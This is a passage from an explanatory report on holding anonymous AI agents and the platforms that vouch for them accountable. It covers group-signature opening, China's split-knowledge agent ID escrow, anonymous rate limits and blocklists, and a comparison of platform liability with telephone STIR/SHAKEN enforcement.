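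In a common design, every signature contains the member's number, encrypted with the opener's public key. The following example again uses arithmetic modulo 23 and $g = 2$, whose powers repeat every 11 steps. The opener's private key is $d = 7$, its public key is $D = 2^7 \bmod 23 = 13$, and Dana's member number is $M = 3$. Her phone picks a random $r = 4$ and computes

$$(g^r,\ M \cdot D^r) = (16,\ 3 \times 18) = (16,\ 8) \pmod{23}$$

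To open the signature, the opener raises 16 to the power 7 to get 18, then divides 8 by 18 to get 3. For the next booking, the phone picks $r = 9$ and gets the pair $(6, 9)$. The opener again finds 3, but with numbers of realistic size, nobody else can tell that the two pairs contain the same member number.

The phone also has to prove in zero knowledge that it encrypted the number the platform certified for its key. Otherwise a dishonest user could encrypt a neighbour's number. The opener can prove that it decrypted the number correctly, using the same kind of proof that a VOPRF issuer uses to show which key it applied. This stops the opener from blaming someone else.

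The platform keeps a list that matches number 3 to Dana's account, but it doesn't need a log of her requests. Her phone has to generate its own private key and keep it secret from the platform, or the platform could sign requests in her name. For an assistant that runs on the platform's servers, a trace reference would be simpler.

#### Requiring several parties to open a signature

With a single opener, one dishonest employee or one stolen key can expose every user. Threshold opening splits the opener's key among several parties, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to open a signature. For example, the platform, a consumer ombudsman and a court could each hold a share, with any two of them able to open a signature.

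To divide the key 7, a trusted party or a joint procedure picks a random number, say 3, and computes $7 + 3z \bmod 11$ for $z = 1, 2, 3$. The shares are 10, 2 and 5. Each share on its own fits every possible key, so it reveals nothing about the key. The first two shares together give the key as $2 \times 10 - 2 = 18$, which is 7 modulo 11.

The parties never need to rebuild the key. To open $(16, 8)$, the platform computes $16^{10} \bmod 23 = 13$ and the ombudsman computes $16^2 \bmod 23 = 3$. They combine the results the same way, as $13^2 / 3 = 18 \pmod{23}$, and divide 8 by 18 to get Dana's number. If the ombudsman and the court both refuse, the platform can't open the signature.

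*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2006 proposal by Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath with combining threshold group signatures and tracing in which only law enforcement learns the name. It also lists the practical difficulties of running such a system for a whole country. Many institutions would have to manage, replace and recover key shares, and a legitimate trace would fail if too few of them were available. The state would probably appoint these institutions, so the mathematics would guarantee that several had agreed but not that they were independent.

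### Dividing the link between two agencies

He and colleagues describe a system for China that divides records instead of a key. One government agency holds the person's name, another records which agents belong to that person, and the services that the agents call have neither the name nor a way to find it. They call this split-knowledge binding.

A person proves their identity once, with a face check, to a service run by China's Ministry of Public Security. The service sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a public institution under the country's planning agency. The person then registers each agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential stating that the agent belongs to a verified person. The agent uses the credential to prove this to services that ask, and those services keep the proofs.

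| Party | Knows the person's name | Knows the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Yes | No |
| State Information Center | No, only the reference number | Yes |
| Service that the agent calls | No | Yes, by its public identifier |
| Legal authority, after a trace | Yes | Yes |

To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels the Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then compels the Ministry to match that number to a name. Neither agency sees the complete link between the agent and the name, even during a trace.

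The paper comes from people with a stake in the system. The lead author heads Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The other three work for state bodies, including two that help run the system. All four disclose these ties and ask readers to take them into account. They scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026. The paper predates the launch and contains no operating data, so it can't show whether the system opened on time or how well tracing works in practice.

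#### Does a remedy require the user's name?

He and colleagues argue that only attribution to a legal person, human or corporate, supports a legal remedy. A victim who can observe everything an anonymous agent does still has nobody to sue. A bad reputation may warn others but doesn't compensate the victim, and preventive controls will always miss some harm. Attribution requires linking the harmful action to an agent and the agent to a person. In the Chinese system, the proofs that services keep provide the first link, and the two agencies together provide the second.

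*Binding Agent ID* reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that an AI agent has no legal status of its own, so the law has to treat its actions as those of a person or organization. It proposes recording the link between a user's and an agent's identifiers on a public blockchain, whereas He and colleagues hide that link from businesses.

A lawsuit needs a defendant, but the defendant doesn't have to be the user. In the Chinese system, people run agents on their own devices or cloud accounts, so there may be no company to sue instead. But Dana's platform is a legal person that signed a statement about her request. If its contract makes it pay for missed appointments, the clinic can recover the money without learning who missed them.

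Attribution may also not lead to any action. By September 2026, it was publicly known which company's agent had broken into the Medicare portal. The Australian police still opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The person a trace identifies may also not be the one responsible. He et al. expect a black market in which people lend their identities for money. Since the Chinese system checks each person only once, a person who does this could register any number of agents for someone else.

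#### Objections to escrow

He and colleagues acknowledge that their split relies on institutions, not cryptography. Both agencies belong to the same state, and an authority that can compel both can identify anyone. No technical control would block an improper request. They concede that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better, but adopting one would have meant redesigning China's national login service.

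The split protects people if a thief or a dishonest employee gets into only one agency's records. He and colleagues add that the split makes state tracing more visible, because each trace can leave a record at two agencies. But no oversight body can combine those records to reconstruct a complete trace, and the system doesn't notify the person identified. The records would expose abuse only if someone independent could demand both sets, a reform the paper describes as still needed.

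Security researchers have long opposed systems that give governments a way into private communications. As the paper summarizes their objections, such systems create a tempting target for attackers, add dangerous complexity and set a precedent for more access. The paper presents the first objection as answered, because the design has no single database to steal, and the second as partly answered, but it doesn't claim to answer the third. A power created for serious crimes could later extend to minor offences or routine surveillance, and only law and oversight can prevent that.

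The system also lets the state cut off all of a person's agents at once without looking up the person's name. The paper does not specify which agencies may order this or how the person could appeal. At its harshest, it summarizes the case against the design as "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". He and colleagues reply that registration is currently voluntary and that escrow is defensible only where courts credibly constrain the tracing authority, but they decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

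Even the protection against businesses is limited. An agent has the same public identifier at every service, so a booking company and a restaurant service could combine their records about Dana's agent. According to the paper, an agent that books one household's appointments can also reveal its owner through those bookings.

The clinic would gain little from this kind of escrow. It couldn't look up the person behind the forty bookings itself, so it would have to persuade a legal authority to start a trace. At 55 euros each, the missed appointments cost it 2,200 euros, and few authorities are likely to compel two government agencies to produce records over a loss that small.

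## Limiting and blocking abusers without identifying them

A booking company can block a customer without knowing the customer's name. It can refuse every request under that customer's pseudonym, or return a trace reference to the platform and ask it to stop vouching for the account. Both methods need something that links a new request to an old one. When the platform won't help, or when users hold anonymous credentials that even the platform can't trace, the company has to limit or block people whose requests all look unrelated.

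### What anonymity rules out

Rescorla and Barnes examine which of the controls that websites want over bots are still possible with Anonymous Bot Authentication. A site can still limit each client's requests. It can also admit only clients that meet a condition, such as being a non-profit, or that take part in a scheme, such as paying for access. It can't keep a list of particular clients to admit or refuse, or audit what one client has done. It also can't build up a reputation for a client from what it observes, so the attester has to do that.

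An attester that vouches only for hospitals partly gets around the ban on lists, because it gives a clinic something like an allow list of hospitals. But if only one hospital in the region uses that attester, the clinic knows which hospital is calling. Rescorla and Barnes warn that privacy gets worse as such distinctions get finer.

Losing the audit may do more harm, because some attacks show up only as a pattern. In credential stuffing, for example, an attacker buys a thousand stolen passwords and tries them one by one at the booking company. If the attacker had to use one pseudonym, the company would see a single customer fail to log in hundreds of times, but with anonymous credentials the attempts look like hundreds of strangers each mistyping a password. Sites can still look at network addresses, as Rescorla and Barnes point out, but these help little when all of a platform's users share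 a few addresses.

Users can get around even the rate limits by lending each other their credentials. If Dana never uses the restaurant service and her neighbour never uses the booking company, each can use both credentials at the service they do use and get twice the normal allowance.

### Refusing the next token

Nobody can cancel an ARC credential once a user has it. A user allowed 1,000 requests can make all of them at every service, even after one service has recognised an attack. Cloudflare describes two ways to cut off such a user.

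The first pairs ARC with ordinary Privacy Pass tokens:

1. Dana's software starts with an ARC credential and one token.
2. It sends the token with its first request, along with proof that it holds the credential.
3. The service checks both and decides whether the request is acceptable. If it is, the service signs a new blinded token and returns it with the reply.
4. The software uses the new token for its next request. If the service withheld the token, the software can't make another request, however many uses the credential has left.

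Because only one token is in circulation, Dana's assistant has to wait for either the booking company or the restaurant service to return a token before it can contact the other. If the restaurant service withholds the token, Dana loses access to the booking company too. Cloudflare gives the example of a request that breaks one site's rules for bots but that other sites would have accepted.

The service also has to decide whether to block someone based on a single request, so it must either block people for one odd request or tolerate an attacker who makes a hundred mildly odd ones.

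Cloudflare's second scheme lets suspicion add up. With invented amounts, it could work like this:

1. The issuer gives Dana's software an ARC credential good for one use at each service.
2. The software spends that use on its first visit to the booking company, which gives it an ACT balance of 100 credits.
3. For each later request, the software puts up 30 credits. The company refunds 29 if the request looks harmless and none if it looks suspicious.
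4. If the company is confident that the request is part of an attack, it returns no new credential at all.

After three suspicious requests, an attacker has 10 credits left and can't put up the 30 needed for a fourth. The company never learns that the three requests came from the same person. A user whose requests all look harmless can make 71 of them.

This block applies only at the booking company, because each service issues its own balance. It lasts until the issuer gives the attacker another ARC credential. An agent still has to send requests to the same service one at a time.

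Under both schemes, the service must judge a request before it replies. *BLAC*, by Tsang, Au and colleagues, criticises a similar token-renewal scheme, published by Syverson and colleagues in 1997, for this requirement, because services usually discover misbehaviour long after the user has disconnected. For example, a patient may miss an appointment three weeks after booking it, long after the company has returned the token.

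### Blocking someone after the fact

An anonymous blocklist contains records of past requests instead of names. When the booking company decides a request was abusive, it adds that request's record to the list. It then serves only visitors who aren't responsible for any record on the list, without learning who they are.

*Nymble* (Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, 2011) blocks abusive users without identifying them by using two managers that must not share their records. The first checks something that is hard to get in large numbers, such as a network address, and gives the user a pseudonym without learning which service she wants. The second sees the pseudonym and the service's name, and gives her a series of tickets, for example one for every five minutes of the day. Each ticket comes from a secret seed, and hashing one seed produces the next. If the service complains about a ticket, the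 second manager gives it the user's current seed. The service can then compute her remaining tickets for that day and refuse them. It can't run the hash backwards, so her earlier visits stay unlinkable.

Nymble is fast, but the service has to report abuse on the same day as the request, and the block lasts only until the end of that day. It would stop someone who is flooding the booking company with requests this afternoon, but it would do nothing about someone who books today and misses the appointment next week.

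BLAC has no such deadline and no managers who could expose a user. Dana's phone holds a secret $x$, which the party that enrolled her never sees. For each session, the phone picks a random string $s$ and computes

$$t = H(s \,\|\, \text{service})^x$$

The company stores the pair $(s, t)$ as its ticket for that session. In the small group used before, with arithmetic modulo 23, let $x = 3$. If the hash for one session is 13, then $t = 13^3 \bmod 23 = 12$. If the hash for the next is 16, then $t = 2$. In a group of realistic size, the company can't tell that one person produced both tickets.

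If the blocklist contains a stranger's ticket with hash 9 and $t = 4$, Dana's phone has to show that $9^x$ isn't 4 without revealing $x$. It computes $9^3 \bmod 23 = 16$, divides by 4 to get 4, and raises that to a random power, say 6, which gives 2. It sends the 2 with a zero-knowledge proof that it used her certified secret in the calculation. If the ticket had been hers, the division would have given 1, and every power of 1 is 1. The company therefore accepts any result except 1.

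A service can also allow a few offences before it blocks anyone. The booking company could tolerate two missed appointments and refuse a customer after the third, still without learning who missed them. It can forgive someone by removing a ticket.

The phone has to repeat its calculation for every entry. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) reports that a BLAC proof takes 144 bytes per entry, so a list of 10,000 tickets requires 1.4 megabytes per request. A booking company might accept that, but a large website could have millions of entries.

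SNARKBlock divides the list into chunks. The user's software makes and stores one proof for each chunk. For each request, it combines these proofs into a single short one that hides their reuse. New users first have to process the whole existing list, though a service could let them skip entries from before they joined. All users also have to process additions, which takes up to 200 seconds of computing for every 12,000 new entries. *ShadowBlock* (2025) also objects that removing a single entry forces all remaining users to redo their proofs. If the service left a gap where the entry had been, though, users should only have to redo the proof for that chunk.

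Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *zk-promises*, take a different approach, in which the work depends on a user's own recent activity. Dana's phone holds a hidden record of her standing, and a booking works as follows:

1. The phone proves that her standing is good enough and gives the company a callback, a one-time number that lets the company change her record later in certain fixed ways.
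2. If she misses the appointment, the company publishes the number with an instruction, such as to lower her reputation or ban her.
3. Her phone compares its open callbacks with the published ones and applies any instructions. It has to prove that it updated the record correctly, so it can't skip a bad one.
4. At her next request, the phone proves that her standing is still good enough and that it has checked all its callbacks recently, for instance within the last 24 hours.

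The company can therefore impose a temporary ban or a lower rate limit, but a ban may not take effect for up to a day.

| System | Service's work per request | Data the user sends when the list has 4 million entries |
|---|---|---|
| Nymble | About 1 ms | One ticket |
| BLAC | Proportional to the list | 549 MiB |
| SNARKBlock | Proportional to the logarithm of the list | 130 KiB |
| zk-promises | 2.8 ms for any list | Less than 1 KB |

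Shih and colleagues estimate that a system the size of Wikipedia would need 347 milliseconds of the user's computing time per request, plus at most 585 milliseconds a day for each open callback. They assume that callbacks expire after a day, because 90% of the edits that Wikipedia's editors reject are undone within five hours. A clinic would need to keep callbacks open for months. Still, on the eight-core desktop computer that Shih and colleagues used, checking a patient's four open bookings would take less than two and a half seconds a day. Their code isn't ready for a real clinic. According to the download page for *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), the software is full of security vulnerabilities and is only for performance tests.

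#### Coming back with a new account

A blocked user who can open another account loses very little. Shih and colleagues point out that this weakens bans even on sites where everyone uses a name. Mozilla concludes that a limit has to depend on something scarce, such as a phone number or a paid subscription. Mozilla's own design, PACT, could still let a blocked user start over. An Anchor issues Endorsements in batches, so unless the system prevents it, someone with a bad Credential could exchange another Endorsement for a new Credential.

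Services can also make new accounts less useful. In the example program by Shih and colleagues, an account with a good reputation can make ten edits a day, while a new account can make only one.

### Deposits that a user can lose

Some older schemes punish overuse by exposing the user. In some forms of electronic cash, spending the same coin twice reveals enough information for the shop to compute the spender's identity. A rate-limiting nullifier, a technique from the Ethereum cryptocurrency's developer community, uses a similar method to take away the user's deposit.

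Dana locks up 50 euros under a secret number, and anyone who discovers the number can claim the money. Each request reveals one point on a straight line that starts at the secret. With a secret of 3 and a slope of 5, the line is

$$y = 3 + 5x \pmod{11}$$

where $x$ comes from a hash of the request. A request with $x = 2$ reveals $y = 2$. Like one share of a split opener's key, that point alone reveals nothing about the secret. If Dana's phone uses the same line for a second request, with $x = 4$, it reveals $y = 1$. Anyone who has both points can compute the slope, $(1-2)/(4-2) = 5 \pmod{11}$, and then the secret, $2 - 5 \times 2 = 3 \pmod{11}$.

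For a limit of ten requests an hour, the phone gets ten lines an hour. It proves in zero knowledge that each point lies on one of these lines and that the deposit exists. Resending an identical request reveals the same point again, so a lost connection doesn't cost Dana anything. But a software fault that uses one line for two different requests costs her 50 euros. It can also expose her earlier requests, because the phone normally computes the slopes from the secret, and anyone who has the secret can recompute them and recognise those requests.

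A service that sees a repeated ARC tag can refuse the request. A deposit helps when several servers accept requests before comparing their lists, since the penalty still applies once they compare them. A 2026 proposal for zero-knowledge API credits applies rate-limiting nullifiers to prepaid calls to online services.

#### Who decides that a user broke the rules

The equation detects only overuse. Tsang, Au and colleagues note that all schemes that count uses have this limit. For example, a website can't define posting an offensive video as logging in too many times. A missed appointment isn't overuse either, so someone has to declare that Dana missed it.

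If the clinic decides whether a patient missed an appointment and also keeps the deposit, it earns money from every false claim. Destroying forfeited deposits would remove this incentive, but the clinic would then get no compensation for a real missed appointment. An independent arbiter could pay the right side but would need evidence. For example, the front desk could give each patient a code on arrival, and Dana's phone could use it to reclaim her deposit. Shih and colleagues mention escrow as a possible workaround for simple cases but expect it to be hard to extend to complicated rules.

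Blocking needs less agreement about who is right. A BLAC user stays anonymous even when blocked, so each service can apply its own standards, and a service that blocks Dana by mistake denies her access without exposing her identity. If she wants to contest the block, she can prove that the ticket on the list is hers. The company then learns which session she is contesting, but nothing about her other sessions.

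### A flood, a fraud and a dangerous request

Anonymous limits work best against the forty false bookings. If the booking company allows each user three bookings a month, one account can cost the clinic 165 euros instead of 2,200. An attacker would need 14 accounts to fill forty slots, which would cost 280 euros if each account requires a 20-euro subscription. A hostile competitor might still pay that. If new users may make only one booking until they have turned up for it, the attacker needs forty accounts and 800 euros.

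Any reasonable limit would allow a single fraudulent booking. Suppose a patient pays with a stolen card and attends the session, and the bank reverses the payment six weeks later. With Cloudflare's schemes, the company can't act on the reversal, because it approved the request when it arrived. With BLAC or zk-promises, the company can refuse the same person's next booking, but the clinic has still lost 55 euros. A deposit could cover the loss if an arbiter accepts the bank's notice as proof and the patient didn't pay the deposit with the stolen card too.

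In the third case, a man asks the clinic's agent when his former partner has her next appointment, so that he can wait for her outside. He may have a perfect record, and because he needs only one answer, he won't mind if the clinic blocks him afterwards or keeps his 50 euros. None of the anonymous sanctions would stop him, though tracing might help the police find him later.

The rule for accepting risky requests gives the same result. If a good request earns a company $5 and a bad one could do $1 million in harm, the company should accept only if the chance of a bad request is below about 1 in 200,000. Allowing each user a single request doesn't reduce the harm that request can do, and a small deposit barely changes the calculation. The clinic has to control what its agent will do for anyone. It can refuse to discuss a patient's appointments unless callers prove they are that patient, which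 here means they are no longer anonymous to the clinic.

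## Holding the vouching platform to account

Blocking an abuser doesn't pay the clinic back, and few authorities will trace the abuser over a missed appointment. The clinic and the booking company can instead turn to Dana's platform, whose signature they accepted. The platform has an address and a bank account, and it decided which users to vouch for.

The booking company can respond to bad requests by giving the platform's users less access or by taking the platform off its list. Either step damages the platform's reputation and drives away customers who want an assistant that can book a physiotherapist. But both also hurt honest users, and the booking company can't credibly threaten a platform that brings in half of its business. A contract that makes the platform pay for losses lets the booking company recover money without cutting anyone off.

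### What the platform agrees to pay for

The platform can promise that its attestations are true, for instance that it verified the account and that the user approved the booking. It can also guarantee the user's conduct, and pay if she doesn't turn up. If Dana approves a session and then forgets it, the attestation was still true, so the clinic gets nothing unless the platform guaranteed her conduct. The forty false bookings may also have come with true attestations, if a user with a verified account approved every one.

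A platform that pays the clinic can charge the user afterwards. If it can't trace her, it has to recover the loss through everyone's subscription fees.

Having to pay gives the platform a reason to check its users. Suppose it vouches for 10,000 bookings a month at 55 euros each, and 3% of the patients don't come, so the clinics lose 16,500 euros. A better account check that costs 50 cents per booking and lowers the rate to 1% would save 11,000 euros at a cost of 5,000. But if the clinics bore the losses, the platform would spend the 5,000 euros and save nothing.

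If the platform repaid each loss in full, the clinic would have less reason to send reminders, and it could claim for appointments that patients kept. The contract can have the clinic bear part of each loss, say 11 of the 55 euros. It also has to allow for a platform that promises more than it can pay, for example by requiring a deposit or insurance.

### How card payments move the loss

When a thief pays online with someone else's card number and the cardholder disputes the charge, the shop usually bears the loss. 3-D Secure, a protocol used by the major card networks, lets the shop ask the cardholder's bank to check who is paying. The bank may ask the customer to approve the payment in its app, or approve it without asking, based on data from the shop. If the bank authenticates the customer but the payment is fraudulent, the bank generally bears the loss. The rules vary by network, country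 and type of payment, and a shop that asks to skip the check usually keeps the risk.

The shop doesn't have to examine how the bank recognises its customers, because the bank pays for its own mistakes. The same arrangement would suit the booking company, which can't examine the platform's checks. But the bank has in effect promised only that its statement about the customer is true, so the shift in liability covers only payments that the cardholder didn't make. If a customer complains that the goods never arrived, the shop is still liable.

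Banks and shops also have contracts that bind them to a card network's rules, including its dispute procedure. Dana's platform and the clinic share no such network, so they would have to agree on who decides whether she missed her appointment.

3-D Secure wasn't designed for cases where the customer is genuine but their AI agent buys the wrong thing. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has users sign "mandates" that record what an agent may buy, which gives banks and shops evidence in a dispute. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched the same month, the shop remains the merchant of record, so disputed payments are normally still charged back to the shop. Neither protocol by itself makes the assistant's company pay for its model's mistakes. That would take a contract or a change in the card networks' rules.

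### Phone companies that vouch for callers

American telephone networks are the largest test of companies vouching for their customers. Callers can spoof their number, making a false one appear on the recipient's screen. To deter this, a system called STIR/SHAKEN has the caller's phone company sign a statement about the call, which the recipient's phone company verifies. A US law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, to mandate the system on their internet-based networks by June 2021 (FCC, 2026).

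The signed statement is a kind of JSON Web Token, like Dana's attestation. It contains the caller's number, the number called, the time, and one of three attestation levels. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the system, sets out what each level asserts:

| Level | The company can identify its customer | The company has verified the customer's link to the number |
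|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No | No |

A company may use A or B only for calls it puts onto the network itself. C suits a company that brings in calls from abroad and has no relationship with the callers.

The statement also contains an opaque origination identifier, a 128-bit value that the signing company chooses. It can stand for a customer, a group of customers or a piece of equipment. Other companies can't tell what it stands for, but they can quote it in a complaint, and the signing company can then look up where the call came from. It works like the trace reference in Dana's attestation, except that a phone company may use the same value for many calls. A caller loses little privacy this way, because the recipient normally sees a phone number anyway.

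#### How reliable the attestations are

TransNexus, which sells software against robocalls (automated calls, many of them fraudulent), collects figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives these shares:

| Level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
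| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The attestation level is informative, since a C-level call is almost five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level call. But A-level calls are so common that, by these figures, about 39% of the robocalls in the table had the highest attestation. Among the ten companies with the largest share of robocalls in their signed traffic, 71% of calls had A-level attestation. The proportion was 89.4% a year earlier, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

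An A-level attestation on a robocall doesn't prove that anyone attested falsely, because a company that calls thousands of people from its own number can qualify for an A even if the calls are unwanted. The FCC cites better evidence of false attestations. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found an A or a B on more than half of them. That figure includes B's, which don't vouch for the number. Transaction Network Services (TNS), a call analytics company, looked at calls from invalid numbers, which nobody can have the right to use. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of these calls, and smaller carriers gave an A to 57%.

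Many calls still arrive with no attestation. TransNexus found signatures on 54.8% of calls in August 2026, the highest share it has recorded, up from an 18-month low of 38.0% in September 2025. TNS (2026) reports that the largest carriers signed 85% of the traffic among themselves in 2025, while smaller carriers signed 17.5% of theirs. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, and many smaller carriers still use older ones.

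#### Lingo Telecom and the cloned voice

Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Biden. According to the FCC, political consultant Steve Kramer was responsible. He had hired Voice Broadcasting Corp., which used Life Corp. to send the calls through the phone company Lingo Telecom. Lingo gave an A-level attestation to 3,978 spoofed calls. It relied on its customer's assurance of having a verified link to the numbers and made no effort to check.

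In May 2024, the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) proposed fining Lingo $2 million. In August, Lingo settled for $1 million, or about $250 per call, and agreed to a compliance plan with rules on knowing its customers, as Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M* (2024) reports. The FCC brought a separate case against Kramer, so Lingo had to answer for its attestations even though the regulator knew who was behind the calls.

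Something similar could happen between the booking company and the clinic. Lingo was at the end of a chain of companies, and it presented a customer's unverified claim as its own statement. When one company resells another's phone service, the company that signs the call may know only the reseller and not the caller, which the FCC calls a knowledge gap.

#### Removal from the network

A phone company needs permission to sign calls. An industry body called the Governance Authority sets the conditions and can withdraw that permission. By May 2026, it had permanently withdrawn permission on its own initiative only from companies that hadn't paid their fees or supplied the revenue data used to calculate them. It had also acted after FCC enforcement, and it reported that some companies accused of improper attestations had corrected the problem. The FCC suspects that the authority relies on an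 overly formal complaint process and may be too forgiving. The FCC proposes to make the authority vet companies before they can sign, and asks whether ten business days is enough to review evidence against a company.

The FCC's stronger sanction is to remove a phone company from its Robocall Mitigation Database, where all phone companies must register. Other phone companies must then refuse its calls. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies, which can return only with its approval (ConsumerAffairs, *FCC bars more than 1,200 telecom providers for robocall violations*). On 2 September 2026 it removed another 14 that had ignored orders to correct their filings (Sandberg, *FCC CRACKDOWN ON ILLEGAL ROBOCALLERS!*). Phone companies also have 24 hours to answer requests to trace suspicious calls. In November the FCC removed eight that hadn't answered, bringing the total since January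 2025 to more than 1,400 (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*).

The companies removed in September and November lost access for bad filings and failing to respond, so these removals don't show that the FCC has got rid of false attestations. But a failure to respond is much easier to prove than a false attestation. A booking company could use the same rule and stop accepting a platform that repeatedly fails to answer complaints within a set time.

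The FCC has also acted against companies that merely pass calls along. It proposed a $4.5 million fine against Voxbeam for carrying traffic from Axfone, a foreign company missing from the database. American Banker's *FCC hits telecom firm that enabled bank impersonation calls* notes that the case so far consists of allegations and a proposed penalty. Mondaq's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider* explains the amount. Of 60,873 calls, the FCC verified 2,250 and applied $2,500 to each, totaling $5.625 million. It then subtracted 20% because Voxbeam blocked Axfone within 24 hours of the first trace request. A contract between AI companies could include a similar discount to encourage platforms to act quickly after their checks fail.

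### What carries over to AI platforms

A company that earns money from traffic has a reason to vouch generously. Numeracle, which sells identity checks for callers, told the FCC that phone companies are paid for the volume of traffic, not its integrity. Numeracle profits from stricter checks, but the figures on A-level attestations fit its explanation. An AI platform also gains when more of its users' requests go through, and it faces consequences for a false attestation only if someone imposes them.

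Vague definitions make this worse. The STIR/SHAKEN standard lets each phone company decide what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number, and relies on the company's concern for its reputation to keep it careful. The FCC believes some companies interpret this too broadly, and now proposes to list acceptable methods. A field such as `verified_account` has the same weakness unless a contract defines it.

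The phone figures also suggest that bad vouchers can be few and easy to find. The phone company ZipDX analysed a sample of calls and attributed 80% of the illegal ones to 25 carriers, out of nearly 11,000 companies in the FCC's database. Such a count is possible when signatures identify the signer. TransNexus advises phone companies to consider each signer's record as well as the attestation level, and a booking company could do the same with platforms.

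Investigating vouchers also takes less work than investigating users. The FCC contrasts those 11,000 companies with 471 million phone lines when it explains why it wants stricter checks on companies than on callers. Under its proposal, a phone company would ask the companies that send it calls about their owners, finances, past investigations and customers, verify the answers, and keep monitoring their traffic. A booking company has far fewer platforms to investigate, so it could check them just as thoroughly.

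Other parts of the phone system are a poor guide to vouching for agents. A call attestation covers the number, not the purpose of the call, so the figures don't measure how often a platform would misstate what Dana approved. They also don't show how vouching works with anonymous users, since the recipient of a call gets a number to block or report. Phone companies also have to deal with old networks that can't carry signatures, although the FCC now proposes to ban unsigned calls on internet-based networks, but a booking company that is only starting to accept agents can require an attestation from the first day.

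The biggest difference is that the FCC can order every American phone company to block a rogue one within two days, while no authority can make every booking company in the world drop an AI platform. Booking companies would have to warn one another, as universities do under Sirtfi, and each decide for itself whether to act.

### Judging platforms that the receiver can't see

The receiver can apply any of these sanctions only if it knows who vouched. PACT deliberately hides this from the Moderator, so the Moderator has to start everyone at the level that suits its weakest Anchor.

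It can't use the average, because abusers choose where to get their Endorsements. If nineteen Anchors charge 20 euros for an account and one gives accounts away, an attacker will go to the free one. Davidson and colleagues describe the same effect in Privacy Pass. If an issuer accepts either a device check or a CAPTCHA, its tokens prove no more than the easier of the two.

The Moderator therefore needs to find the weak Anchor without learning which Anchor any particular user has. Mozilla proposes to do this with encrypted aggregate scores, using multiparty computation, in which several servers compute a result together although none of them sees all the data. Mozilla gives few details, but a simple version with three Anchors could work like this:

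1. Dana's software writes a row of numbers with a 1 for the Anchor that endorsed her and a 0 for each of the others: $(0, 1, 0)$.
2. It picks a random row, $(38, 71, 5)$, and computes a second row, $(62, 30, 95)$, so that the two add up to the original if one keeps only the last two digits. It sends one row to each of two servers run by different organizations. Neither row on its own reveals anything about her Anchor.
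3. The Moderator later marks forty requests as abusive. Each server adds up its rows for those forty and publishes only the total.
4. The totals are $(57, 12, 88)$ and $(47, 19, 17)$. Together they give $(4, 31, 5)$, so 31 of the forty requests came from users of the second Anchor.

That Anchor may have more users. If it endorsed 31,000 of 40,000 requests, its users are no worse than anyone else's. The servers therefore have to count all requests as well as the abusive ones. They also have to refuse totals for very small groups, because a total for a single request would reveal the user's Anchor.

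An attacker could put the 1 in the wrong place and blame a competitor. To prevent this, the software would have to prove that its row matches the Endorsement it used, but Mozilla's post doesn't explain how it would do that. Dana also has to trust the two servers not to combine their rows.

If the scores are honest, the Moderator can drop an Anchor whose users cause more than their share of harm. In principle it could also bill the Anchor. If each of the forty requests was a missed appointment, the second Anchor would owe 1,705 euros for its 31. But the Anchor couldn't check the bill against its own records or charge the users responsible, because neither side knows which 31 requests they were. An ordinary attestation that names the platform makes accountability much simpler, and if the platform has millions of users, its name reveals little about Dana.

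### Few vouchers, and people without one

Holding platforms accountable also makes it harder for new ones to enter. A new assistant has no track record and may not be able to afford a deposit. The number of contracts is another obstacle. If 50 platforms each signed separate contracts with 2,000 booking companies, that would take 100,000 contracts. Signing through one central organization, as in card payments, would take only 2,050, but that organization could shut out any platform it liked.

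Privacy is another reason for Privacy Pass to have few attesters and issuers, because a user is harder to single out in a larger crowd. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power in those companies. They suggest that a body representing many interests could decide who may take part, much as already happens with the companies that certify websites. Alternatively, several attesters could share the job, making it easier for users to switch between them.

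Mozilla objected to the same power in earlier systems. Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have shown websites which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using. The attester could have decided which systems qualified, and each website could have decided which software to admit. Mozilla argues that building a new browser would have become virtually impossible if websites had kept lists of approved browsers.

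Mozilla views Apple's Private Access Tokens more favorably because they keep visits unlinkable and show that rate limits work. But they require a device whose manufacturer decides which software is acceptable. Mozilla also sees no safe way to let other organizations vouch for users, because the attester and the issuer could collude, and in an open system any website could take either role. If such tokens spread, access to the web would depend on owning expensive hardware from a few manufacturers.

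#### Criticism of PACT

PACT lets any website with a suitable relationship to its users become an Anchor. A VPN provider, for example, could vouch for its subscribers. But Search Engine Journal writes that deciding who may issue tokens amounts to deciding who counts as human online, and that this power goes to the same few infrastructure companies. Cloudflare, which announced PACT in June 2026 with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify, had already faced similar complaints. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* objected that the company decides on its own which AI bots to put on its blocklist, and could have a conflict of interest when a bot competes with one of its partners.

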